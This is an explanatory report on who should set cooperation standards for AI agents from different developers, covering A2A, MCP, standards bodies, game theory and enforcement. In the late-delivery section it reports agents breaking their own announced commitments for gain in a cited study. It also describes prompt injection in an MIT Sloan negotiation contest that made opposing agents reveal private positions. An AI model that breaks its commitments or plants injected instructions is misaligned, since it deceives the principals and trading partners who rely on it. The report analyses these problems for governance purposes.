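# Who should set cooperation standards for AI agents from different developers?

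## What is a cooperation standard for AI agents, and who could issue one?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, with limited supervision, for example by buying, booking or negotiating. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and is often not the business that uses the agent. When two businesses trade, their agents may come from different developers that have no agreement with each other. A cooperation standard is a published set of rules that lets such agents deal with one another. Format standards cover only how agents find, identify and message each other, while conduct standards would cover how agents must behave, such as requiring them to keep agreements.

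Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to settle binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* says Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods, within limits that people set. The supplier is often still represented by a person, but if an agent took that role too, the two agents would clearly need common rules.

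### A late delivery

Suppose a retailer has ordered 2,000 cases of bottled water for Monday, ahead of a promotion the following weekend. On Friday the supplier's bottling line breaks down. The retailer's purchasing agent runs on one developer's model, and the supplier's sales agent runs on another's. The two agents have to agree on a new delivery date, and perhaps on a split shipment or a discount.

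The agents need to know who is writing, because a fraudster who could pass for the supplier's agent might redirect the payment or the goods. They also need a common message format, so that each agent's software can tell an offer from a question and match either one to the right order.

The next issue is whether an agent has the authority to make an offer. If the supplier's agent offers 5% off, the retailer's agent cannot tell whether the offer binds the supplier, because the supplier may have allowed its agent to change dates but not prices.

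The hardest need to meet is a reason to believe what the other side says. When the supplier's agent says that no stock is left, that may be true, or the stock may be going to a customer who pays more. When it promises 1,000 cases by Thursday, the retailer will turn down other suppliers because of that promise. The retailer can rely on it only if it is a commitment, which is a promise that the promiser has no way to break, or one whose breach can be detected and would leave the promiser worse off. Even well-formed messages can deceive or manipulate the agent that receives them. PYMNTS also reports on a competition run by MIT Sloan researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one successful entrant used prompt injection. It planted instructions in its messages, and the opposing agents followed them and gave away their private negotiating positions.

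A participant in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes most of the internet's protocols, drew up a similar list of needs, using the example of booking a restaurant. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) raises the questions of how agents will discover each other and each other's capabilities, how one will send a request to another, and how people will control the permissions and credentials they hand over. The list does not include how an agent will decide whether to believe the answer it receives.

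### MCP, A2A and their rivals

Two format standards matter most at the end of 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI system to tools and data; the retailer's agent would use it to look up stock levels. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, passes messages and tasks between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how the second protocol works. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its owner's website that identifies the agent and lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and opens a numbered Task, which moves through defined states such as working, waiting for input and completed. The two agents exchange Messages, and the work produces an Artifact, here the revised delivery schedule. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the retailer's agent never sees the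 supplier's model, memory, tools or plan. The Agentic AI Foundation, a consortium within the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols.

For the late delivery, A2A supplies the message format and much of the identity check, since an agent can sign its card cryptographically and the retailer can then confirm which web domain the card came from. A2A supplies much less on authority. An agent can stop in the middle of a task to ask for authorisation, and the request travels up the chain until a person decides. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. So if the supplier's sales manager approves the discount, the retailer can't tell from A2A whether the approval extends to the second shipment, or whether the manager can withdraw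 it on Monday. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that Cisco began, offers its own identity service and so has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the paper quotes the specification's wording. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also concludes, from a legal perspective, that the parties have to make further arrangements before one agent has legally meaningful authority towards another.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) offers a partial remedy for purchases. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) describes the protocol's two records, an Intent Mandate for what the human asked for and a Cart Mandate for what the agent is buying. Anyone who holds both can compare the purchase with the request.

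The protocols offer the least help with deciding whether to believe another agent. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes its own protocol, observes that existing ones overwhelmingly prioritize communication. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five protocols by the question each was designed to answer, and only one, ERC-8004, addresses which agents to trust. ERC-8004 is a draft protocol for the Ethereum blockchain that lets those who have dealt with an agent leave signed scores in a public registry. A good score would give the retailer some reason to believe the supplier's agent, but it would not show whether the stock has run out.

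The field around MCP and A2A is crowded. The table lists the main entrants as of late 2026.

| Protocol | Who began it | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | How an agent uses tools and data |
| A2A | Google | How one agent hands work to another |
| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | Structured messages between agents; merged into A2A in August 2025 |
| Agent Network Protocol | An open-source project | Discovery and messaging without a central registry |
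| AGNTCY | Cisco | Agent discovery and identity |
| Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) | Enterprise Neurosystem Group, later Ecma International | A standard envelope for messages in ordinary language |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | Authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face | How agents find tools and services |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Purchases through agents |
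| AP2 | Google, with PayPal | Authorisation of payments by agents |
| Agent Transport Protocol | An independent proposal | A replacement for HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, for agent traffic |
| ERC-8004 | Ethereum contributors | Registries of identity, reputation and validation |

The initials ACP can stand for IBM's protocol, the commerce protocol, or an Agent Client Protocol that connects coding agents to programmers' editors. An analyst interviewed for Branscombe's *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) called the situation a "land grab". *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* (2026) expects no single protocol to dominate everywhere, while the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) takes IBM's merger as a sign that the field is converging on one. Both may be right, because the 6G paper covers settings as different as vehicle networks and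 the open web, and many of the protocols in the table do separate jobs. A2A has few direct rivals for the narrower job of passing work between two companies' agents. The main ones are the Agent Network Protocol and NLIP, and even NLIP's designers present it as a complement.

### How a standard comes to bind

Engineers use the word "standard" loosely, for any published specification that enough people follow to make their products work together. ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations, reserve it for a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus, and by that measure MCP is not a standard. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, note that the distinction is less clear in practice, because protocols often become standards through use. The retailer and the supplier each need the other to follow the text, whatever it is called, and there are three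 ways to bring that about.

One is adoption in the market. No authority requires anyone to use MCP, yet OpenAI began supporting its competitor's protocol in March 2025, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. Companies adopt it because of network effects, meaning that each new user makes the protocol more useful to the rest. Common protocols also spare businesses the cost of custom connections, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains. Connecting ten systems to one another takes 45 custom links, while a shared format takes one implementation per system. A supplier can ignore the format, but it loses orders by doing so. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the specification holds considerable power over everyone else without formal authority.

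A standard can also bind by contract. The retailer and the supplier might write into their supply agreement that each will honour whatever its agent accepts up to a certain sum, that both agents will use a named version of A2A, and that both companies will keep the message logs in case of dispute. Courts or arbitrators can then enforce these promises and award damages, which they could not do merely because a standard was widely adopted. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a retailer with thousands of suppliers will not want to draft different clauses for each, so a standard form used by the whole trade is appealing.

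The third way is law. A government can require a standard, as the United States did when it ordered federal websites to encrypt their connections with HTTPS. It can also reward compliance, as the European Union does with harmonised standards, which are written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets one has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

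Official backing does not guarantee use. In the 1980s ISO and the forerunner of the ITU's standards arm developed a set of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), with the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC. Its rival, TCP/IP, had working software and a growing number of university users. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees working on OSI were corresponding by email that ran over TCP/IP. Government mandates for OSI faded on both sides of the Atlantic. The mandate for HTTPS fared better, helped by free certificates that made encryption cheap and by browsers that began to warn users about sites without it.

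### The candidates

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, counts at least eight organisations working on some part of AI standards, and governments are working on them too.

Developer consortia are groups that companies join voluntarily to write specifications together. The Agentic AI Foundation, founded in December 2025, had 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Trade associations can write contracts instead of code. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, for example, publishes the master agreement that banks around the world use to trade derivatives, and a similar body could draft terms for dealings between agents.

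The IETF has no members. Anyone may join a working group, and the groups decide by rough consensus, without formal votes. They must answer objections but don't need unanimity. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are companies and other organisations, develops standards for the web.

Formal standards bodies adopt standards through recognised procedures and voting. National standards organisations vote at ISO and IEC, whose joint committee SC 42 handles AI. The IEEE, an association of engineers, puts its standards to a ballot of individuals or companies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has begun work on standards specifically for AI agents. Europe has its own bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which produce harmonised standards.

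National governments can legislate, buy only products that comply with a standard, or convene other parties to develop one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative whose stated aims include cementing "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is also developing agent standards. Governments could also act together, for instance through a treaty under which each state recognises the credentials that agents obtain in the others.

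### Four tests

The candidates differ in who takes part, how fast they work, who controls them and how far their authority extends. Each difference produces evidence that an outsider can check.

Legitimacy concerns who may take part in making a standard, and whether those it affects can contest the result. It can be judged from membership rules and appeal procedures. Ecma International, the industry association that standardises JavaScript, admits only organisations that hold formal membership. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Ecma standardised NLIP, researchers from elsewhere could contribute only as technical advisers through an outside group. At the IETF, twenty eligible participants can petition for a committee with the power to remove a leader. A small bottling company affected by a standard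 would want to know which of these sets of rules produced it, though a right to take part is of little use to the company if it cannot spare an employee to attend.

Speed is the time from a proposal to a text that others can use. A2A took eleven months to go from its launch in April 2025 to a frozen version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. NLIP took eighteen months. Work began in June 2024, moved to Ecma that December, and produced a standard in December 2025. That is respectable for a body with formal procedures, and it is evidence against the common belief that only companies can keep up with AI. Developers could build on A2A from its first weeks, but Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details. An early draft saves less time than the dates suggest if everyone has to rewrite their software a year later.

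Capture is control of a rule-making process by the interests it is meant to govern or balance. Checking for it involves finding out who holds the votes, chairs and editorships, and who pays them. Formal openness does not prevent capture by itself. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis of the IETF in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft documents from 2010 to 2019, and companies employ some participants to work there full time. Such figures show who has the opportunity to shape a rule in their own favour. Proving that someone did so also requires a decision that favoured one firm and a record of how it was made.

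Fragmentation is the division of agents into groups with incompatible standards, especially along geopolitical lines. The test of whether a standard avoids this is whether rival blocs adopt it. A2A shows some promise. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants the same way. Alibaba has joined the foundation. But Huawei's assistant and WeChat are both Chinese products, so their use of A2A shows that the format has spread to China, not that agents are using it to work together across borders.

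Headline counts of adoption can also mislead. More than 150 organisations support A2A, but API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found only 65 that publish an Agent Card, and a client that follows the specification could read the cards of just ten. Better evidence would be a Chinese supplier's agent and an American retailer's agent rearranging a late delivery without custom code.

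## Should a standard fix how agents exchange messages or how they behave?

Agents need rules for both how they exchange messages and how they behave. Companies have good reason to follow a message format once others use it, but a rule of conduct requires an agent to give up a gain, so whoever issues the rule must ensure that somebody can detect and penalize violations.

### The late delivery, message by message

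On Friday the retailer's purchasing agent has to move its order for 2,000 cases of water. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes almost the same use, in which a shop's order agent contacts suppliers' agents through A2A.

The retailer's agent first fetches the supplier's Agent Card. The card may be unsigned, because specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists signatures as optional. If it is signed, the retailer can check that nobody altered the card after it was signed, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains.

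The retailer's agent then sends a message asking for a new date. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the supplier's agent answer directly or open a Task. Ghumare notes that an agent now causes an error if it streams a progress report before opening the Task.

Suppose the supplier's agent needs to check whether a split shipment is acceptable. It sets the task's status to "input required", the retailer's agent agrees to the split, and the status returns to "working". Each message carries a role, either "user" or "agent", and one or more parts, which hold text, files or structured data. The supplier's agent then returns an Artifact, in this case a schedule with 1,000 cases on Thursday and 1,000 on Friday, and marks the task completed.

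Both agents could follow all of this and still cheat. The supplier's agent may have reported that the warehouse was empty when it held 1,500 cases. The documentation for A2A's Go programming language library, on pkg.go.dev, lists errors for an unsupported version, missing credentials and a caller without permission, but A2A has no error for a false statement.

A2A also does not cover whether the parties keep the agreement. "Completed" means the agent has finished its work on the request, which here was to produce a schedule. If no lorry comes on Thursday, the retailer's agent cannot complain within the same task, because a completed task accepts no further messages.

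A third gap is that A2A does not require agents to show restraint. The retailer's agent could place the same order with five suppliers, let each of them set stock aside, and then cancel four of the orders. Cancelling is a standard A2A operation, although under the specification "success is not guaranteed". The specification does not cover who pays for the stock that the four suppliers held back.

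Format standards can change a great deal without changing how agents behave. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026) calls the July 2026 version of MCP a break with the earlier standard, and the changes it describes are the end of protocol-level sessions and a formal system for optional extensions. A2A also has extensions, and an agent can reject a client that does not declare support for one it requires. A conduct standard could be written as an extension, for example one that attaches a due date and a signature to every promise, which would make a broken promise easier to prove. But an agent gives up nothing by declaring support, so the extension alone would not give it a reason to keep its promises.

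### Two games

Game theory can show why formats and conduct need different treatment. Suppose the retailer's side has built its software around format X and the supplier's side around format Y. In each cell below, the first number is the retailer's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

| | Supplier uses X | Supplier uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer uses X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Retailer uses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

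If both use X, the supplier would have preferred Y, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. Likewise, if both use Y, the retailer would have preferred X but would lose just as much by switching alone. This is a coordination game, so once the two sides have settled on a format, neither gains by leaving it and nobody has to police the choice.

Someone still has to set a standard format. If nobody does, each side has to guess which format the other will use. The guesses are in balance when each side picks its own format three times in five. At that rate, the supplier can expect 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from X and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from Y, so it has no reason to favour either. The two sides then match in only 12 cases out of 25, and each earns 1.2 on average. With a standard, even the side whose format isn't chosen gets 2, so almost any authority is better than none. The side whose format is chosen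 gets an extra 1, which is what a side stands to gain by capturing the body that sets the format.

Honest disclosure works differently. If the supplier truthfully reports how much stock it has, and the retailer truthfully reports the latest delivery it could accept, they find the best schedule.

| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Retailer cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

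If the retailer is honest, the supplier gets 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If the retailer cheats, the supplier gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. The supplier does better by cheating either way, and the retailer has the same payoffs, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Publishing a standard for honest behavior doesn't change the payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change these payoffs. Suppose someone catches a cheat with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *L*. Cheating an honest partner then yields 5 − *pL* on average, and honesty yields 3, so an agent gains nothing by cheating if *pL* is at least 2. If only one cheat in four is caught, *L* must be at least 8, four times the gain from cheating without a penalty. Against a partner who cheats, that gain is only 1, so the same penalty keeps an agent honest even if it distrusts the other side.

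The penalty has to be larger if honest parties are sometimes punished by mistake. This can happen because a supplier whose lorry breaks down looks much like one that never meant to deliver. If honest parties suffer the penalty with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ 2. With *q* at 0.05, *L* has to rise from 8 to 10.

Firms that trade every week can already penalize cheating. If one is caught cheating and relations worsen, each side's payoff drops from 3 to 1 a week, so the cheat loses 8 over four weeks. Strangers whose agents meet only once on the open web can't penalize cheating this way, so they most need a standard.

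### Who can detect cheating, and who can punish it?

The chance of detection depends on access to evidence. The retailer can see at its own loading bay whether 1,000 cases arrived on Thursday, so *p* is close to 1 for that promise and a penalty of 2 is enough. The supplier's claim that it has no stock left is much harder to check, because that would take an auditor or inspector with access to its warehouse records. A conduct standard would therefore do well to start with promises about visible events and leave statements about hidden facts for later.

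Bodies that write formats do little to raise either *p* or *L*. They can raise *p* indirectly by requiring signed messages and durable records, but they don't inspect warehouses or impose fines. A consortium can expel a member or withdraw a certificate, and the size of that penalty depends on how much the membership or certificate is worth. Independent auditors and certifiers can raise *p* if companies give them access.

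Contracts provide a real penalty, *L*, but a limited one, because courts in common-law countries usually award damages to compensate the victim, not to punish. An honest retailer that meets a cheat gets 0 instead of 3, so damages would be about 3, and *pL* would reach 2 only if the retailer could prove at least two out of every three cheats. Governments can raise *p* by demanding records and *L* by setting fines well above the victim's loss, but only within their own territory.

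If an agent's conduct leads to a fine, the business that uses it or its developer pays, and must then change how the agent behaves. Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency to AI, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all work badly on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. In the game, uninterpretable decisions lower *p*. Speed makes the problem worse, because an agent could cheat hundreds of partners before anyone investigates the first complaint.

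### Agents that read each other's code

In theory, two agents could do without *p* and *L*. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a program to a computer that runs both, where each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

In the disclosure game, the two programs' texts match and each side gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts don't match, so the other program cheats and that player gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the promise to cooperate needs no outside enforcement, even between strangers who meet once.

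Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this type can uphold any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it. In the disclosure game, that minimum is 1. The possible outcomes include mutual cheating and lopsided deals, such as 4 for one side and 1.5 for the other. Commitments can also uphold collusion. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites clauses that promise to match competitors' prices, which can keep all sellers at the monopoly price.

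The matching test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. Later designs compare behaviour instead of text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one in which an agent cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The small chance of unconditional cooperation eventually ends the chain of simulations within simulations.

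None of this carries over directly to the retailer's and supplier's agents. Their developers keep the models secret, and A2A is designed so that neither agent can see how the other works. Publishing the models would not help much, because a large model is billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether it will keep a promise. Two developers' models would also never match. To simulate the supplier's agent, the retailer would need a copy of it and its private instructions, and could then test manipulations on the copy until one worked. The supplier could also show one model and run another.

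Several methods could serve as partial substitutes. An auditor whom both companies trust could examine the supplier's agent without revealing it to the retailer. Attestation, in which a computer chip signs a statement of what software it is running, could then confirm that the audited version is in use, though not that it is honest. The companies could also let a small certified program, rather than their models, make commitments by checking the stock database and signing offers. Such a program can be short enough to read, and both companies can run the same text, so Tennenholtz's comparison becomes usable again.

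A deposit requires no insight into the agent. The supplier could leave a sum with a third party, who pays it to the retailer if the cases of water don't arrive. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) count such escrow payments as "commitment devices", along with legal contracts and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out when their conditions are met. They expect software devices to be more useful than legal threats in the short term, because it is unclear how reliably language models respond to threats. But a smart contract needs a trustworthy source of data about the world, in this case about whether the water arrived.

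Certification has a worse record. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because the certificate attracted companies with the most to hide. Certificates for AI agents could become similarly unreliable if developers choose and pay their own certifiers.

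### An earlier attempt to standardise sincerity

Researchers and companies tried to require honesty in agents' messages long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, produced standards for software agents from different developers. Those agents followed explicitly programmed rules. FIPA standardised how they found each other and exchanged messages, as A2A does now, but it also tried to define what the messages meant.

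In FIPA's standard, as Poslad (2007) describes it in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, each message had a type, such as "request", and fields naming the sender, the receiver and the vocabulary in use. In Poslad's example, a customer's agent asks a hotel's agent to book a suite. FIPA used a formal logic to define each type in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions, specifying the preconditions for sending the message and the effect the sender intended. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender had to believe it. A supplier's agent that reported an empty warehouse while it knew of 1,500 cases there would have violated the standard.

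Critics objected that outsiders could not tell which agents complied with the standard, which they argued made it useless. The retailer might prove that the warehouse was full, but not that the supplier's agent had known it. The critics added that one cannot take sincerity for granted in commerce. FIPA had seen part of the problem. Poslad explains that it left agents' internal behaviour out of its specifications partly because outsiders cannot easily observe it, yet beliefs and intentions are internal too.

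The critics proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An agent that informs another of a fact becomes answerable for its truth, and an agent that promises a delivery must make it, whatever it believed when it sent the message. An outsider can check both commitments against events. The critics' objection also applies to any conduct standard that forbids "intent to deceive", because a language model's intentions are no easier to establish from outside. A workable rule would compare what the agent said with what happened.

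### Do current agents keep their promises?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the announced and actual actions of nine language models. Each model received the rules of a game, an announcement of what it would do and the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private. In one of the six games, fishermen who share a lake announce their catches, and everyone gets nothing if the total is too high.

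The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The 56.6% figure overstates the harm because some departures hurt nobody. When a model could profit at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time on average, compared with 72.9% when it could profit without hurting the group. The 38.4% rate is the relevant one for a conduct standard, and it is still high.

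The set-up favoured promise-breaking. The researchers wrote the announcements, so no model was breaking a promise it had worded itself, and each game lasted one round. They told the models to maximise their payout, and breaking an announcement carried no penalty (*L* was zero). The results show the behaviour that a conduct standard would face without enforcement. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Shi and colleagues suggest testing penalties next.

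The researchers also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the models, more than half of that reasoning showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking its word. A ban on deliberate deception, a modern version of FIPA's approach, would miss these cases.

Agents also mishandle promises when they have nothing to gain. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) studied group chats in which one party may try to cancel a promise made to another. Larger models, and models that reason at length, dropped promises when anyone directly cancelled them. Smaller models kept promises even after the party owed had released them. For example, a large model that had promised a retailer a Thursday delivery might well drop the promise if a haulier's agent in the chat announced that the delivery was off. An explicit rule about who may release a promise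 corrected this deference, so a conduct standard could help here simply by being written down and given to the agents.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent could never have kept. The supplier's agent might promise to send a warning if the lorry runs late, although nothing will restart the agent once the task closes. A penalty afterwards would come too late to help the retailer. A standard could instead require businesses to test before deployment that an agent promises only what its tools and running time allow.

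### Proposals for conduct rules

Few current proposals contain rules this specific. *Cooperative AI and Governance* comes fairly close. It was published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The foundation wants developers to test several agents together and to train agents to cooperate rather than collude, coerce or deceive.

Its latest proposal concentrates on enforcement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, of September 2026, came out of a Paris workshop with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It recommends action in five areas:

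- **Identify:** standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave towards one another, including for conflict and collusion.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** liability, insurance and procurement standards.

Identification, evaluation, monitoring and reporting would all raise *p*, and incentives would provide *L*. These are the right tools for the disclosure game, but someone still has to define what counts as cheating.

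Chan and colleagues explain the need for such machinery by pointing out that road safety depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. They note that some devices work only if nearly everyone adopts them. An agent ID, for example, is useless if other parties can't recognise it. But a company that installs a layer for people to review and stop its agent's actions benefits at once, whatever others do. A common authority is therefore most valuable for IDs.

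Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a detailed ID scheme in which a registry gives each agent a pseudonymous identifier. It works like a licence plate, since a trading partner sees only the identifier but the registry can trace it to a legally responsible person. A separate profile would record what the agent may do and who approved it, so the retailer could check whether the supplier's agent was allowed to offer a discount. Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new law or government body and could start with voluntary adoption. That is plausible for the identifiers, since companies gain by using the same ones, but less so for penalties, and their own plan relies on due process of law to release private data after an agent causes harm.

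Testing also needs coordination. The supplier's developer cannot find out how its agent treats the retailer's agent unless the retailer's developer makes that agent available. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that evaluations of several agents may be hard to organise, and suggests that researchers work with regulators and standards bodies in fields such as finance that already face similar risks.

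Governments have so far paid more attention to accidents than to cheating. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that standards bodies and cybersecurity agencies in several countries now treat interactions between agents as a core risk. It lists dangers such as cascading failures, deadlock and overloaded resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, explicitly excludes cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, such as when a supplier tells its agent to hide stock.

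*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) observes that the governance layer Chan and colleagues call for does not yet exist at the protocol level, and IETF participants disagree about whether the security of an agent's behaviour belongs in a protocol at all. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a seminar to follow up its memo, the questions for discussion included who was best placed to carry out the five actions.

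## Can the leading AI developers set the rules among themselves?

The companies that build the leading models know how their agents work and can change them without anyone's permission, so they are natural candidates to write the rules. They meet in several consortia, which have produced format standards within months, but no consortium has issued a rule on how one company's agent must treat another's.

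### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety and security of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund the forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. According to the forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also promise at least three years of financial support.

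The forum's mandate is to identify best practices, support the development of standards, advance safety research and help companies and governments share information. It does not include the power to give members orders.

In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier AI and threats to it. Such an agreement could help against the prompt injection that worked so well in the MIT Sloan negotiation contest, because the first developer to spot an attack like that could warn the others. But warning rivals about an attack doesn't commit a developer to keep its own agent from using it.

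The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to the end of July 2026, shows growing attention to agents. In March the forum answered a US government request for information on agent security. It published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June and a brief on agents and biological tools in July. The forum classes both papers as issue briefs, and the list contains no rules for conduct between members' agents. This is unsurprising because the forum works mainly on large dangers to the public, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, rather than smaller problems like a false stock report.

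### The Agentic AI Foundation

The foundation that hosts MCP and A2A has many more members. The Linux Foundation launched it on 9 December 2025 with three founding projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP. Block, which owns the payments business Square, contributed goose, an open-source framework for building agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a simple file of instructions for coding agents working on a software project.

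Companies pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation at the Platinum, Gold or Silver tier. The eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 18 Gold and 23 Silver members joined with them. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 more members in February, and Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put the total at 190 in May. None of those 140 new members joined at the Platinum tier. By August the foundation had 247 members, including Stanford University and the physics laboratory CERN.

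According to Techzine, a technology news site, a Governing Board decides on strategy, budget and membership policy, while a Technical Committee handles technical approvals. The founding announcement doesn't list the fee or board seats for each tier, so a company considering Silver membership cannot tell from it how much say it would have compared with Google.

A membership fee does not buy a vote on the text of MCP, however, because the protocol has its own rules for making changes.

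### How does a change to MCP become final?

Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a formal procedure in July 2025, under which anyone can write a Specification Enhancement Proposal. Suppose an engineer at the bottling company wants Tasks, the part of MCP that handles long-running work, to include a promised delivery date. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the idea would go through five steps:

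1. The engineer takes the idea to the working group responsible for Tasks, in its chat channel or at a meeting.
2. The group decides whether to sponsor it. On a significant matter, the members have at least ten days to object, and silence counts as consent. If a member does object, the group votes.
3. The engineer writes the proposal and builds a working prototype. A design on paper is not enough.
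4. The Core Maintainers, a small group that meets every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. They consider whether the prototype works, who supports the change and whether it fits their roadmap.
5. The engineer adds the final wording, a reference implementation and a conformance test, which checks automatically whether software follows the new text. The proposal then becomes final.

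A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days lapses, although its author can revive it later. The engineer can take part without joining the working group, but only the group's members can block a proposal. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for groups, becoming a member takes three months of sustained contributions and a nomination from a current member. A large developer can easily assign an employee to do that, but a bottling company probably can't.

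A field for the delivery date could pass all five steps, but a duty to deliver on that date would fit the procedure badly. Every requirement in a proposal needs either a test or a documented reason for not having one, and no software test can show that a lorry will arrive. None of the 46 accepted and final proposals on the Model Context Protocol list has a title about conduct between agents. Most have titles such as "Specify Format for Tool Names".

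### Who has the final say?

Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision about the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP governance document calls the role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common term in open-source software. The Lead Maintainers also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose amendments to the governance rules, which need the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. The Core Maintainers therefore cannot abolish the veto unless a Lead Maintainer proposes it.

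The Model Context Protocol governance proposal of July 2025 ties membership to individuals, partly to prevent "capture by any single organization". No company has a reserved seat. Maintainers who change jobs keep their seats, so a company can gain influence by hiring one.

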